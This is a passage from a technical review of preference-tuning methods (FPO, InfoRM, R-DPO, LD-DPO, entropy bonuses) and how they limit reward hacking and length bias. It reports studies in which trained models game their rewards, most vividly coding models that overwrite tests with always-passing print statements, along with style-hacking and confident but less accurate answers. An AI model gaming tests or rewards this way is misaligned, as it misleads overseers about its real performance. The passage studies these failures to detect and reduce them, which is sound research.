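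$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \le \frac{M^2}{2}\,\lVert c_\theta - c_{\mathrm{ref}} \rVert^2$$

where $M$ bounds how strongly features affect the output scores. The argument compares features token by token at the final layer, so it supports a stricter penalty than the pooled one in the loss.

### FPO on Gemma 2

Yin and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 base models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on chat data, then trained them with each method for one pass over UltraFeedback. GPT-4 Turbo compared FPO's answers with each rival's. The table gives FPO's win rates in per cent, with AlpacaEval 2 corrected for length:

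| Rival | AlpacaEval 2, 2B | Arena-Hard, 2B | AlpacaEval 2, 9B | Arena-Hard, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 54.7 | 53.2 | 51.2 | 53.4 |
| DPO | 51.7 | 51.6 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| TDPO-1 | 51.5 | 51.4 | 50.8 | 51.8 |
| TDPO-2 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 50.2 | 49.5 |
| SimPO | 51.1 | 51.4 | 50.2 | 51.0 |

AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions and Arena-Hard has 500, so each figure has a standard error of about two points. None of FPO's leads over other preference-tuning methods in this table is clearly different from a tie. The paper's headline gain of about five points corresponds to the 55.1% raw win rate over the supervised model.

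FPO's gains over every other method on AlpacaEval 2 were smaller at 9 billion parameters. Yin and colleagues suggest this is because an autoencoder of the same width separates a larger model's features less thoroughly. The supervised row also shows that FPO hardly improved on the model it started from. Such light training is a poor test of a regulariser because there is little over-optimisation to prevent.

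FPO ranked 64.1% of training pairs correctly, against 59.9% for DPO and 64.2% for TDPO-2. But SimPO, which has no constraint, reached 63.4%, so most of FPO's lead over DPO probably comes from length normalisation. Answer entropy was 1.68 for both FPO and TDPO-2, 1.66 for DPO and 1.64 for SimPO.

The memory saving is clearer. FPO used about 17% less memory than TDPO-2 and about as much as SimPO, but it requires a pass through the data before training. In an appendix comparison, FPO and SimPO with an ordinary KL penalty gave nearly the same results. FPO had slightly higher entropy (1.68 against 1.66) and a lower length-corrected win rate (50.2% against 50.6%).

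The best results came from a single autoencoder on layer 25, close to the output. Adding a second on layer 24 lowered training accuracy from 64.1% to 58.2%, and using layers 0, 12 and 25 together lowered it to 51.4%, barely above chance. Neither the main paper nor the appendix reports a test for reward hacking.

### Constraining chosen features

Because features have labels, a developer can also penalise a chosen few. Yin and colleagues looked for features linked to formatting, languages, safety and sentiment. They started from the 50 that responded most strongly to single tokens from each domain, then checked them on whole datasets. They trained Gemma-2-2B with and without the constraint on each set:

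| Constrained features | Measure | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | Correct JSON when asked | 46% | 4% |
| French | Answers in French | 80% | 3% |
| Safety-related | Successful attacks | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful content | Successful attacks | 30% | 5% |
| Positive sentiment | Positive outputs | 65% | 5% |

The effects were fairly specific. With the JSON feature constrained, the model still scored 73% on capitalising and 55% on highlighting. With the French features constrained, it still answered in German 45% of the time and in Italian 50%.

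These effects are large, but their cause is uncertain. As defined, the penalty keeps a feature near its value in the reference policy, so it should stop training from changing a behaviour, not remove the behaviour. Constraining French would reduce French output to 3% only if the reference policy hardly wrote French, and the paper gives no scores for the reference policy. The learning rate was also 40 times higher than in the main experiments.

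If the method works as these results suggest, a developer who knew that a preference dataset rewarded flattery could constrain the flattery features and let the rest change, though nobody has yet shown this with FPO.

### Style or substance

Choosing the right features requires knowing which ones preference training changes. To find out, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, froze two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and trained only a small adapter. The adapter takes the activations at one layer as input and outputs a list of features to raise or lower, which the SAE's decoder turns into a correction to the activations. Everything the adapter learns is therefore a change to labelled features. The training used UltraFeedback and the SimPO loss, plus a penalty on the total size of the adapter's adjustments.

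A language model then sorted the features by their descriptions. "Style" covered formatting, lists and punctuation, and "alignment" covered concepts such as ethics, safety and honesty. At 2 billion parameters, the adapter raised the style share of active features by 155% and lowered the alignment share by 44%. At 9 billion, the style share rose by 256% and the alignment share fell by 54%.

A feature can be active without having much effect, so the researchers also switched off the adapter's changes to each group and measured the SimPO loss:

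| Adapter's changes | Loss, 2B | Loss, 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 6.99 | 6.09 |
| All changes active | 2.58 | 2.46 |
| Alignment changes off | 2.63 | 2.67 |
| Style changes off | 5.12 | 3.21 |
| Both off | 5.45 | 4.10 |

In the smaller model, switching off the style features undid 58% of the improvement in loss, while switching off the alignment features undid 1%. In the larger model, which has 9 billion parameters, the figures were 21% and 6%. More than half of the larger model's improvement remained with both groups off, so most of it came from other features.

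Ferrao and colleagues call this "style-hacking" and tested it by training new adapters that could not alter style features. The SimPO loss was worse, as expected, but the 2-billion-parameter model's score on TruthfulQA rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This combination would be expected if the training objective rewarded polish at the expense of truth. The 9-billion-parameter model gained only 0.7 points.

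The adapters also badly damaged performance. The larger model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 75.7% to zero. Blocking style changes raised these scores to only 5.6% and 18.6%. The same model scored 77.8% on GSM8K after ordinary SimPO training of all its weights, so the adapter had learned something different from what a model normally learns in preference tuning. Ferrao and colleagues suspect that, without a KL penalty, the adapter drove style features to extreme values. Their evidence concerns how the SimPO loss pushes on features, and a model may respond differently when all its weights are trained.

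A second audit avoids this problem by examining the data without training anything on them. Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, counted how often each feature of a Gemma-2-9B model was active in preferred and rejected UltraFeedback responses. They took the 50 features most associated with preferred responses, the 50 most associated with rejected ones and 50 at random, and a language model classified them:

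| Type of feature | Preferred | Rejected | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 7 | 5 | 18 |
| Discourse | 28 | 34 | 15 |
| Grammar | 10 | 10 | 11 |
| Structure | 5 | 1 | 6 |

Discourse features manage the conversation, for example with polite openings, filler phrases or requests for clarification. Only one of the most prominent features directly concerned safety, and it marks questions about illegal or harmful activities.

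Both studies found that style outweighs content, but they differ on which aspects of style. Ferrao and colleagues found mostly formatting features, while Wedgwood and colleagues found few structural features and many conversational ones. The studies used different categories, and averaging over many prompts favours features that occur across topics, such as phrases like "I'd be happy to", over those tied to one topic. No person systematically checked the labels in Wedgwood and colleagues' study.

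Neither audit shows that the preferences are flawed, since raters may reasonably prefer a clear layout or a useful question. But FPO's default penalty limits the strongest features whatever they represent, so it restrains features for helpful clarification as readily as those for empty flourishes.

### An outlier penalty from the reward model

Two methods from reinforcement learning target reward hacking. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding et al., 2025) uses features of the reward model instead of the policy. Its reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short vector $s$ before scoring it. The training objective favours vectors that predict raters' choices and penalises any other information they carry about the text. This information bottleneck is meant to discard incidental features that the reward model might otherwise learn to reward.

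The researchers then run the supervised model's responses through InfoRM and record the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of their vectors. During PPO training, they penalise each new response by its Mahalanobis distance from that cloud:

$$r(x,y) - \gamma\sqrt{(s-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu)}$$

This distance measures deviations relative to the usual spread in each direction. If the vectors have standard deviations of 2 along one axis and 0.5 along the other, a shift of 2 gives a distance of 1 along the first axis and 4 along the second. Miao and colleagues call the penalty information bottleneck latent (IBL) regularisation.

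GPT-4 identified hacked responses using a list of known symptoms, such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition. In four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, these responses lay far outside the cloud, while ordinary responses from the same trained models stayed close to it. Euclidean and cosine distances did not separate the two groups clearly.

With a standard reward model, win rates against the supervised model deteriorated late in training. A KL penalty prevented this but limited the gains. InfoRM alone prevented the decline on helpfulness prompts but not entirely on harmlessness prompts, and IBL reduced what remained. The table gives the percentages of comparisons that InfoRM with IBL won and lost, with GPT-4 as the judge and ties left out:

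| Model | Against InfoRM with KL: helpful | harmless | Against InfoRM alone: helpful | harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 57–13 | 30–24 | 28–24 | 39–16 |
| Mistral-7B | 51–16 | 33–27 | 32–19 | 42–20 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51–17 | 32–28 | 32–28 | 35–20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 62–17 | 32–26 | 26–21 | 44–18 |

IBL improved most on InfoRM alone on harmlessness, where some hacking remained. Its advantage over the KL penalty was largest on helpfulness, where little hacking remained and the KL penalty mainly limited the model's improvement. These results are better evidence about reward hacking than a final win rate, because they combine training curves with a direct count of symptoms. However, GPT-4 supplied both the labels and the verdicts, and it checked only for the listed symptoms.

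Like the pessimistic methods, InfoRM cannot remove a bias that the raters share, because the vector keeps whatever predicts their choices, including flattery. The distance penalty would also fail to catch a flattering response if the supervised model's responses were often flattering. The penalty depends on InfoRM, because outliers in a standard reward model's activations did not reliably indicate hacking.

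In DPO, IBL's distance would have no gradient of its own, because it depends only on the text of a response and offline training uses fixed texts. If it were subtracted from the reward, it would act like the uncertainty penalty described earlier and change only how much weight each pair gets. FPO's penalty can act directly offline because training changes the policy's own features even when the text stays the same.

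### A direction for shortcuts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained small models to solve programming problems and deliberately let them rewrite the tests that determined the reward, which made hacking easy to count. The models' first attempts to cheat failed because their own code could not pass the tests they wrote. They went back to trying to solve the problems but seldom succeeded, and then learned to replace the tests with print statements that always passed. By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated 99.9% of the time and Llama-3.2-3B 78.9%.

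To detect cheating from a model's activations, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. One sentence in each pair described gaming a measure, and the other doing the task properly. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 pairs to get a "shortcut" direction and used the other 20 to check it. Projecting a model's activations onto this direction separated cheating from honest attempts with an AUC of 97%, against 51% to 57% for control directions such as verbosity. Similar directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated tracked cheating less closely.

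The training algorithm, GRPO, makes several attempts at each problem and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Wu and Tang standardise the shortcut scores within each group to get $z$, then change the reward of every attempt with a positive $z$:

$$r' = r\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big)$$

They describe this as a discount, but at their setting of $\alpha = 2$ it turns a positive reward negative whenever $z$ is positive, because $\sigma(z)$ then exceeds 0.5 and the factor in brackets is below zero. A successful cheat with a reward of 3.5 and $z = 1$ gets −1.6, whereas with $\alpha = 1$ it would get 0.9. This fits the finding that Phi-4-mini's cheating rate was 84.0% at $\alpha = 1$ and 24.9% at $\alpha = 2$. A correct solution with $z = 0.2$ also falls from 3.5 to −0.35, below a failed attempt that only compiles. If every attempt in a group cheats, those with below-average scores keep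 their full reward.

| Method | Cheating, Phi-4-mini | Cheating, Llama-3.2-3B | Problems solved, Phi-4-mini | Problems solved, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9 | 78.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Removing the direction during generation | 72.3 | 53.4 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a judge model | 31.6 | 23.6 | 8.1 | 4.3 |
| Shortcut penalty | 24.9 | 15.1 | 12.0 | 5.1 |

The penalty cut cheating from 79.0% to 18.1% in Qwen3-4B and from 75.2% to 16.0% in Qwen3-8B. It also recovered most of the lost ability to solve problems, which the researchers measured when the models could not alter the tests. For comparison, models trained without access to the tests solved 15.2% and 6.8% of problems.

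This is direct evidence, which FPO's experiments do not provide, that a feature-level penalty can reduce reward hacking. The penalty's advantage over reading the output is smaller, because a judge model with a general instruction to look for cheating also removed most of the reward hacking. Wu and Tang acknowledge that denying the model write access to the tests would be simpler than either method.

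### Where feature constraints can fail

An autoencoder fitted to the original model may describe the trained one badly, because training can create new features. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Wu and Tang extracted their directions again after reinforcement learning and found them almost unchanged, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, but three broad concepts in small models are an easy case. Wedgwood and colleagues steered models with public autoencoders and with versions refitted to preference data. With Gemma-2-2B, the two tied on average. With Gemma-2-9B, suppressing features scored 3.48 on MT-Bench with the refitted version and 3.04 with the public one. Ferrao and colleagues note that reasoning models in particular can develop new features.

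Even on the original model, the features are incomplete, so the reconstruction $\hat h$ never quite equals $h$. FPO places no penalty on the remainder, on weaker features or on other layers, so training could move the unwanted behaviour there. Features also mix concepts. When Ferrao and colleagues prevented the 2-billion-parameter adapter from changing style, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 7.1% to 2.0%, apparently because features labelled as style were also used in calculation.

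Someone must also decide which features to constrain, and a wrong choice can make the model less safe. In FPO's safety test, constraining the safety features instead of the harmful ones raised the success rate of attacks from 30% to 80%. The labels that guide the choice are uncertain. The language model that sorted features for Ferrao and colleagues agreed only moderately with human annotators, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.76.

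Some recent methods try to find the suspect features automatically. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses SAEs to find features that make a reward model's preferences unstable, and proposes monitoring them during policy training as future work. *IR$^3$* (2026) splits a learned reward into a clean part and a hacking part. A developer can then train on the clean part alone, subtract the hacking part, cap the hacking part's average, or fine-tune on responses that score well without it. If the split wrongly assigns a useful feature to the hacking part, the model learns to avoid that feature.

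## Penalties on length and other visible features

Developers can also penalise visible features of the text. Length is the best-documented exploit of this kind. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model with DPO on two sets of human preferences. Preferred responses were slightly longer than rejected ones in both sets, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's HH dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the Reddit summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long as the responses in the data.

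### How a small bias grows

Part of the growth in length follows from DPO's optimum. If raters add 0.01 to a response's reward for every token, a response ten tokens longer than an equally good rival wins 52.5% of comparisons, a bias that is easy to miss. The optimal policy divides rewards by β, so at β = 0.1 it multiplies the longer response's odds by 2.7, or by about 22,000 if the response has 100 extra tokens. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that models trained with a lower β wrote longer answers.

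The implicit reward is also a sum over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of every token in a response by 0.05, a 40-token response has a log-ratio of 2 and an 80-token response has one of 4. Park and colleagues found little or no link between length and implicit reward on the dataset's recorded responses, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward on the trained models' own answers. The dataset has few responses as long as those answers, so it does little to correct how the implicit reward extrapolates to them.

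*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. It shows that the slope of the DPO loss with respect to each response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, and concludes that length biases the direction of training because long responses have tiny probabilities. But training adjusts the model's parameters, and the gradient of a probability with respect to those parameters is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. The probability therefore cancels, leaving DPO's usual equal weights on the two responses. Length can still matter, because the gradient of a log-probability sums contributions from every token.

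### A price per token

Park and colleagues subtract α for every token from the reward in the objective behind DPO:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Repeating DPO's derivation with this penalised reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \alpha|y| + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term cancels as before, which leaves the length-regularised loss, R-DPO:

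$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{R\text{-}DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta m + \alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

As the first section showed, the added term makes the model learn less from pairs in which the longer response won and more from those in which the shorter one won. If raters add 0.01 per token, α = 0.01 exactly cancels their bias at the optimum, and a larger α makes the model favour short answers. With only one label per pair, however, the loss has no finite optimum, and the length term only changes how strongly each pair counts during training.

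The penalty kept answers close to the supervised model's length. In one comparison on the HH dialogues, ordinary DPO almost doubled answer length within the first tenth of an epoch, and its win rate peaked there. The penalised model improved throughout two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, answers about half as long and less than 40% of the KL divergence. This is unusually direct evidence about reward hacking, because the experimenters identified the flaw, measured it and reduced it. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues later found that a length penalty did not stop over-optimisation on summaries, so length can't fully explain early peaks.

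Park and colleagues also compared penalised models with unpenalised ones whose answers were equally short because of a high β. The penalised models' win rates were higher by nearly 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. For a developer who wants short answers, penalising length is therefore a better first step than raising β.

The results are less favourable at the same β. On summaries at β = 0.05, the penalty lowered the win rate from about 56% to about 45%. Park and colleagues call the change statistically insignificant, but Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, estimate that it is significant. The later estimate appears to be right, since the gap is about 2.5 standard errors with 256 samples per model. Some of the gap may still come from the GPT-4 judge's tendency to prefer longer answers.

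### Length normalisation and LD-DPO

SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length. In the example above, the 80-token response then scores the same as the 40-token one, so dividing by length removes the advantage of extra tokens without penalising them.

LD-DPO, the method that Liu and colleagues propose, changes only the part of the longer response that extends past the end of the shorter one. If the shorter response has $\ell$ tokens, LD-DPO replaces each log-probability with

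$$\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{t \le \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) + \alpha \sum_{t > \ell} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

α lies between 0 and 1. A value of 1 gives ordinary DPO, and 0 removes the extra tokens' contribution. In the worked pair, the preferred response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 30. Suppose the last ten tokens contribute 1.2 of the preferred response's log-ratio of +2. With α = 0.5 applied to both models' probabilities, the log-ratio falls to 1.4 and the margin falls from 7.0 to 6.4.

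Liu and colleagues describe this as separating a preference for verbosity from the other preferences that the extra text carries. But the formula separates them only by token position, so if the preferred response is longer because it finishes a calculation, its final answer counts for less.

### Length-controlled results

A judge that favours long answers can hide the benefit of shortening them. Park and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4's win rates for a set of models correlated at 0.96 with the average number of distinct tokens in their answers. AlpacaEval 2 therefore reports a length-controlled win rate, using a regression that predicts the judge's choices partly from the difference in length to estimate the win rate at equal length. This correction is incomplete, as Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment in which asking the same model for shorter or longer answers moved its length-controlled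 win rate between 23% and 29%.

Liu and colleagues trained six models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on UltraFeedback with each method. They also tested SamPO, which samples the per-token terms of the implicit reward to reduce the effect of length. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent, and the average length of answers:

| Method | Win rate, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Tokens, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Average win rate, six models | Average change in length from DPO |
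|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference tuning | 38.3 | 326 | 19.7 | −17% |
| DPO | 40.2 | 393 | 21.8 | – |
| R-DPO | 41.1 | 318 | 22.5 | −20% |
| SimPO | 39.1 | 374 | 21.7 | −8% |
| SamPO | 40.8 | 368 | 23.0 | −7% |
| LD-DPO | 44.0 | 308 | 25.4 | −22% |

R-DPO shortened answers almost as much as LD-DPO but improved the win rate much less. The comparison gave LD-DPO an advantage, because Liu and colleagues chose the best of ten α values for each model but report only one setting each for R-DPO and SimPO. On Arena-Hard with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, LD-DPO barely beat DPO, at 28.0% against 27.6%, though its answers were 13% shorter.

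Reducing α from 1 to 0.5 shortened the Llama model's answers substantially, and reducing it further shortened them only a little more. Quality peaked at 0.5 and declined at lower values, so the extra text evidently contained some of what raters liked.

### When one bias replaces another

A model that writes shorter answers may still exploit its reward in other ways. Lamparth and colleagues call it "reward bias substitution" when correcting one bias redirects optimisation towards another.

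They begin with a fixed set of responses, the audit set, and fit the proxy reward $\tilde R$ as closely as possible by a weighted sum of visible features such as length and stated confidence. A single-axis mitigation is any change to the reward that moves one feature's weight closer to zero. The standard example subtracts feature $\phi_i$ in proportion to its weight $g_i$:

$$\tilde R'(x,y) = \tilde R(x,y) - g_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

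On the audit set, that feature's weight is now exactly zero and the other weights are unchanged. But optimisation moves the model towards different responses, in which the features may be related differently.

Suppose the features are jointly normal under the reference policy, each with variance 1, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Removing the length term, which has weight $g$, from the reward changes the average of another feature by $-g\rho/\beta$, where $\rho$ is that feature's correlation with length. With $g = \beta = 1$ and a correlation of −0.5 between length and confidence, average confidence rises by 0.5. If length has a correlation of 0.5 with true quality, average quality falls by 0.5. Confidence rises even though its weight in the reward is unchanged, because the reward no longer favours longer answers, which tend to be less confident.

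Lamparth and colleagues prove that an auditor cannot tell from audit scores whether a correction raises or lowers true quality, or whether it changes another bias. They construct four cases, one for each combination of these outcomes, with the same audit set, reward and correction. Only the correlations under the reference policy differ. Every audit score is identical across the four cases, even if the auditor knows the true reward. Measuring quality and the other features in the trained model's answers distinguishes the cases, almost by definition.

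Their definition of substitution covers any change in another unwanted feature, even a decrease, when true quality fails to improve. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the other bias weakens, although it would strengthen if one correlation were reversed.

### The experiments on substitution

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and subtracted λ points of reward for every 100 tokens. Each figure is an average over four runs:

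| Measure | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response length, tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (multiple choice) | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy (open questions) | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE | 25% | 30% | 41% |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The penalty shortened answers but made the model less accurate on open questions and more confident. Without the penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed close to the original model's, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change.

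The evidence of damage is stronger than the evidence that confidence replaced length as a way to earn reward. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the increase in ECE comes from lost accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is plausible, because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models already favour confident wording, but they did not test whether the reward depended more on confidence after training.

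Sycophancy did not change significantly in this experiment. Lamparth and colleagues also analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty might therefore favour endorsement in other experiments.

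Another experiment used five reward models to choose the best of 64 answers to each prompt, with and without two published corrections for length bias. One correction fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it. When answers to all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But selection compares only answers to the same prompt, and among those the average size rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. With this correction, the chosen answers were worse for two of the five reward models and better for two.

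The other correction removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. It brought the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five models and improved the chosen answers for four of them. Some corrections therefore work much better than others, but the pooled correlation would not have shown which ones.

### Correcting a DPO model

Lamparth and colleagues extend the theory to DPO by treating the implicit reward as the proxy. This works because a DPO policy is the optimal policy for its own implicit reward. A developer could correct that reward after training by subtracting $g|y|$. The optimal policy then becomes

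$$\pi'(y \mid x) \propto \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-g|y|/\beta}$$

Responses of equal length keep their relative odds, so the correction affects other features only through their relationship with length. The proof about audit scores also applies to this kind of correction, provided the score is unaffected by reward shifts that depend only on the prompt.

R-DPO, SimPO and LD-DPO change the loss instead, and other methods change the preference data. Both approaches require retraining, and the new model can differ from the old one even among responses of equal length. In theory, R-DPO's optimum is equivalent to subtracting $\alpha|y|$ from the ordinary implicit reward. Training on a finite set of pairs may not reach that optimum, so R-DPO may change other features in ways that do not follow from the formula. To detect substitution, a developer has to compare answers from models trained with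 and without the change. The extension is theoretical, and no DPO experiment has yet shown answers becoming shorter but more confident and less accurate.

### Penalising several features

The obvious reply is to penalise the other biases too. R-DPO's derivation works for any measurable feature, so a developer can add a term for each:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta m + \sum_k \alpha_k\big[\phi_k(y_w) - \phi_k(y_l)\big]\Big)$$

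Each penalised feature needs a reliable measure and a coefficient. Length is easy to count, but flattery requires a classifier, which the model might learn to fool. Features can also overlap. If careful answers are both longer and more hedged, penalties on length and hedging can make answers less careful. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that a successful test can show only that no substitution occurred among the features measured. Of the 30 published works on bias correction that they surveyed, none reported enough to establish even that.

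Flaws that developers don't know about are harder to penalise. A separate automated search of the reward model from the GRPO experiment found that it rewarded made-up supporting details and triple spaces between words, although a judge model preferred responses without them. Automated searches can find features that few developers would think to list, such as triple spaces, but a developer still has to check whether a trained model exploits them.

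Changing the training data can address some flaws without specifying them in advance. RRM pairs each prompt with responses written for other prompts and labels those responses as worse. A reward model trained on these pairs is less likely to favour length or formatting regardless of the prompt. Using this reward model to supply preferences for DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 33.5% to 52.5%, with shorter answers. The method cannot remove a bias that depends on the prompt, such as agreeing with the user's stated opinion.

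### Answers that need to be long

A fixed penalty per token applies equally to padding and to necessary detail. Suppose a complete proof takes 300 tokens more than a sketch, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.1. The penalty lowers the proof's reward by 3 relative to the sketch's. Raters would have to prefer the proof about 95% of the time for training to leave its odds relative to the sketch unchanged. If they preferred it 90% of the time, the optimal policy would reduce those odds by a factor of about 3,100.

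Bu and colleagues (2025), whose results Lamparth and colleagues review, measured this drawback with reward models. Balancing the preference data by length more than doubled the reward model's failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response. After PPO training, the model's answers averaged 125 tokens, compared with 198 for the supervised model. In comparisons with a model trained without balancing, GPT-4o preferred this model's answers 25% of the time and the other model's 45%.

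Bu and colleagues' own method learns how much length should count for each prompt. Its answers averaged 228 tokens, compared with 261 without correction, and won 37% of comparisons and lost 28%. R-DPO could in principle use a different α for each prompt, but the developer would first need a way to tell which prompts call for long answers.

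## What the penalties do once training goes online

Offline training uses a fixed set of responses. A model trained with DPO may drift towards text outside that set, but nobody scores that text. In online training the model generates the responses, a reward model or judge scores them, and the next update reinforces whatever scored well. If the scorer overrates some kind of nonsense, the model may need to produce it only a few times by chance before training makes it common.

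Online training also fixes a weakness of the KL penalty. Offline, DPO limits drift from the reference policy only on the recorded responses, whereas online training estimates the penalty on the model's own text, so the penalty covers whatever the model generates. Methods without a reference policy don't get this benefit, and they lose the protection of training on a fixed set of mostly fluent responses.

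### Entropy without a reference policy

SimPO works offline without a reference policy, and the core of its loss follows from an objective that rewards entropy alone. Çağatan and Akgün tested whether that objective also works online. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. Their algorithm, RLOO, samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. They adjusted the reward model's score $\hat r$ in one of two ways:

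$$r_{\mathrm{KL}} = \hat r - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}, \qquad r_{\mathrm{ent}} = \hat r - \frac{\beta}{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Dividing by length stops the model from collecting a larger entropy bonus by writing more. The rest of the training code was the same for both. Çağatan and Akgün tried six entropy coefficients and several learning rates, in more than 40 configurations, and GPT-4o-mini compared the results with the dataset's reference summaries. The entropy runs went as follows:

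| Model | Learning rate $10^{-6}$ | Learning rate $10^{-7}$ | Learning rate $5 \times 10^{-8}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Over-optimised | Stable | – |
| 2.8B | Over-optimised | Over-optimised | Over-optimised |
| 6.9B | Over-optimised | Stable | – |

With the KL penalty, training was stable at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. The 2.8-billion-parameter runs with an entropy bonus failed even at learning rates 10 to 20 times lower, whatever the entropy coefficient, and never beat the supervised model. The 1-billion-parameter model did improve with the bonus, but entropy was not the reason, since it improved about as much with the coefficient set to zero. The bonus shrank during stable runs and grew during over-optimised ones.

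Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failures to the lack of a restoring force. Suppose a good 40-token summary has a log-probability of −40 under both the trained model and the reference policy. A 40-token string of nonsense has −200 under the reference policy, but the trained model has drifted far enough to give it −100. With β = 0.05, the KL penalty subtracts 5 points from the nonsense and nothing from the summary. The entropy term adds 0.125 to the nonsense and 0.05 to the summary. It pulls the model towards equal probability for all strings, nearly all of which are nonsense.

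The divergence between successive versions of the model fits this account, as it stayed bounded under the KL penalty but kept growing in the entropy runs. Tightening the algorithm's own limit on each update didn't stop the 2.8-billion-parameter model from over-optimising, even with a limit as small as 0.0001.

To test whether the entropy term itself did harm, a further experiment reversed its sign, so that the model earned reward for low entropy. The 1-billion-parameter model then trained without over-optimising at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, where every entropy bonus had failed. With 2.8 billion parameters, no coefficient worked. Small ones stalled learning and larger ones again led to over-optimisation, so neither sign of the term replaced the reference policy at that size.

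The experiments are good evidence that an entropy bonus can't replace the KL penalty online, but weaker evidence that the bonus causes the damage. Each configuration ran once, on one task, and the middle-sized model did worst, which is odd and may be chance. Çağatan and Akgün also call the failures reward hacking, but they measured rewards and win rates and didn't identify a flaw that the models exploited, so over-optimisation is the safer description. The results don't count against SPL or H-DPO, which keep a cross-entropy term that ties the model to the reference policy.

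### Entropy and diversity in reasoning training

Reasoning models learn largely from problems whose answers a program can check. *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this training makes their output less varied. An entropy bonus is the obvious remedy, but simple arithmetic suggests that a useful coefficient is hard to find.

Suppose a response has 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, which allows about $e^{5410}$ different strings, and that $e^{250}$ of them are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn nothing. With an entropy coefficient α and no reference policy, the best policy gives correct responses odds of $e^{1/\alpha + 250 - 5410}$ to 1. These odds fall below 1 once α exceeds about 0.00019. A slight increase in α past this value switches the optimal policy from almost always correct to almost always nonsense.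 At this value, spreading probability evenly over every correct response earns an entropy bonus of only 0.05, compared with the reward of 1 for being correct. A coefficient low enough to be safe therefore gives little incentive for variety. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and a reference policy would penalise nonsense, so usable coefficients may be higher in practice.

Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by rewarding variety in the text itself. They add a diversity score, computed from features such as vocabulary and structure, to the reward for a correct answer:

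$$R = \delta R_{\mathrm{acc}} + (1-\delta) R_{\mathrm{div}}$$

They applied this with GRPO to models already fine-tuned to reason from several people's perspectives. The table gives results in per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on BBQ, a set of ambiguous questions:

| Training | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 85.9 | 81.7 |
| Then DPO | 86.4 | 60.4 |
| Then GRPO | 94.3 | 85.5 |
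| Then GRPO with diversity reward | 94.5 | 86.3 |

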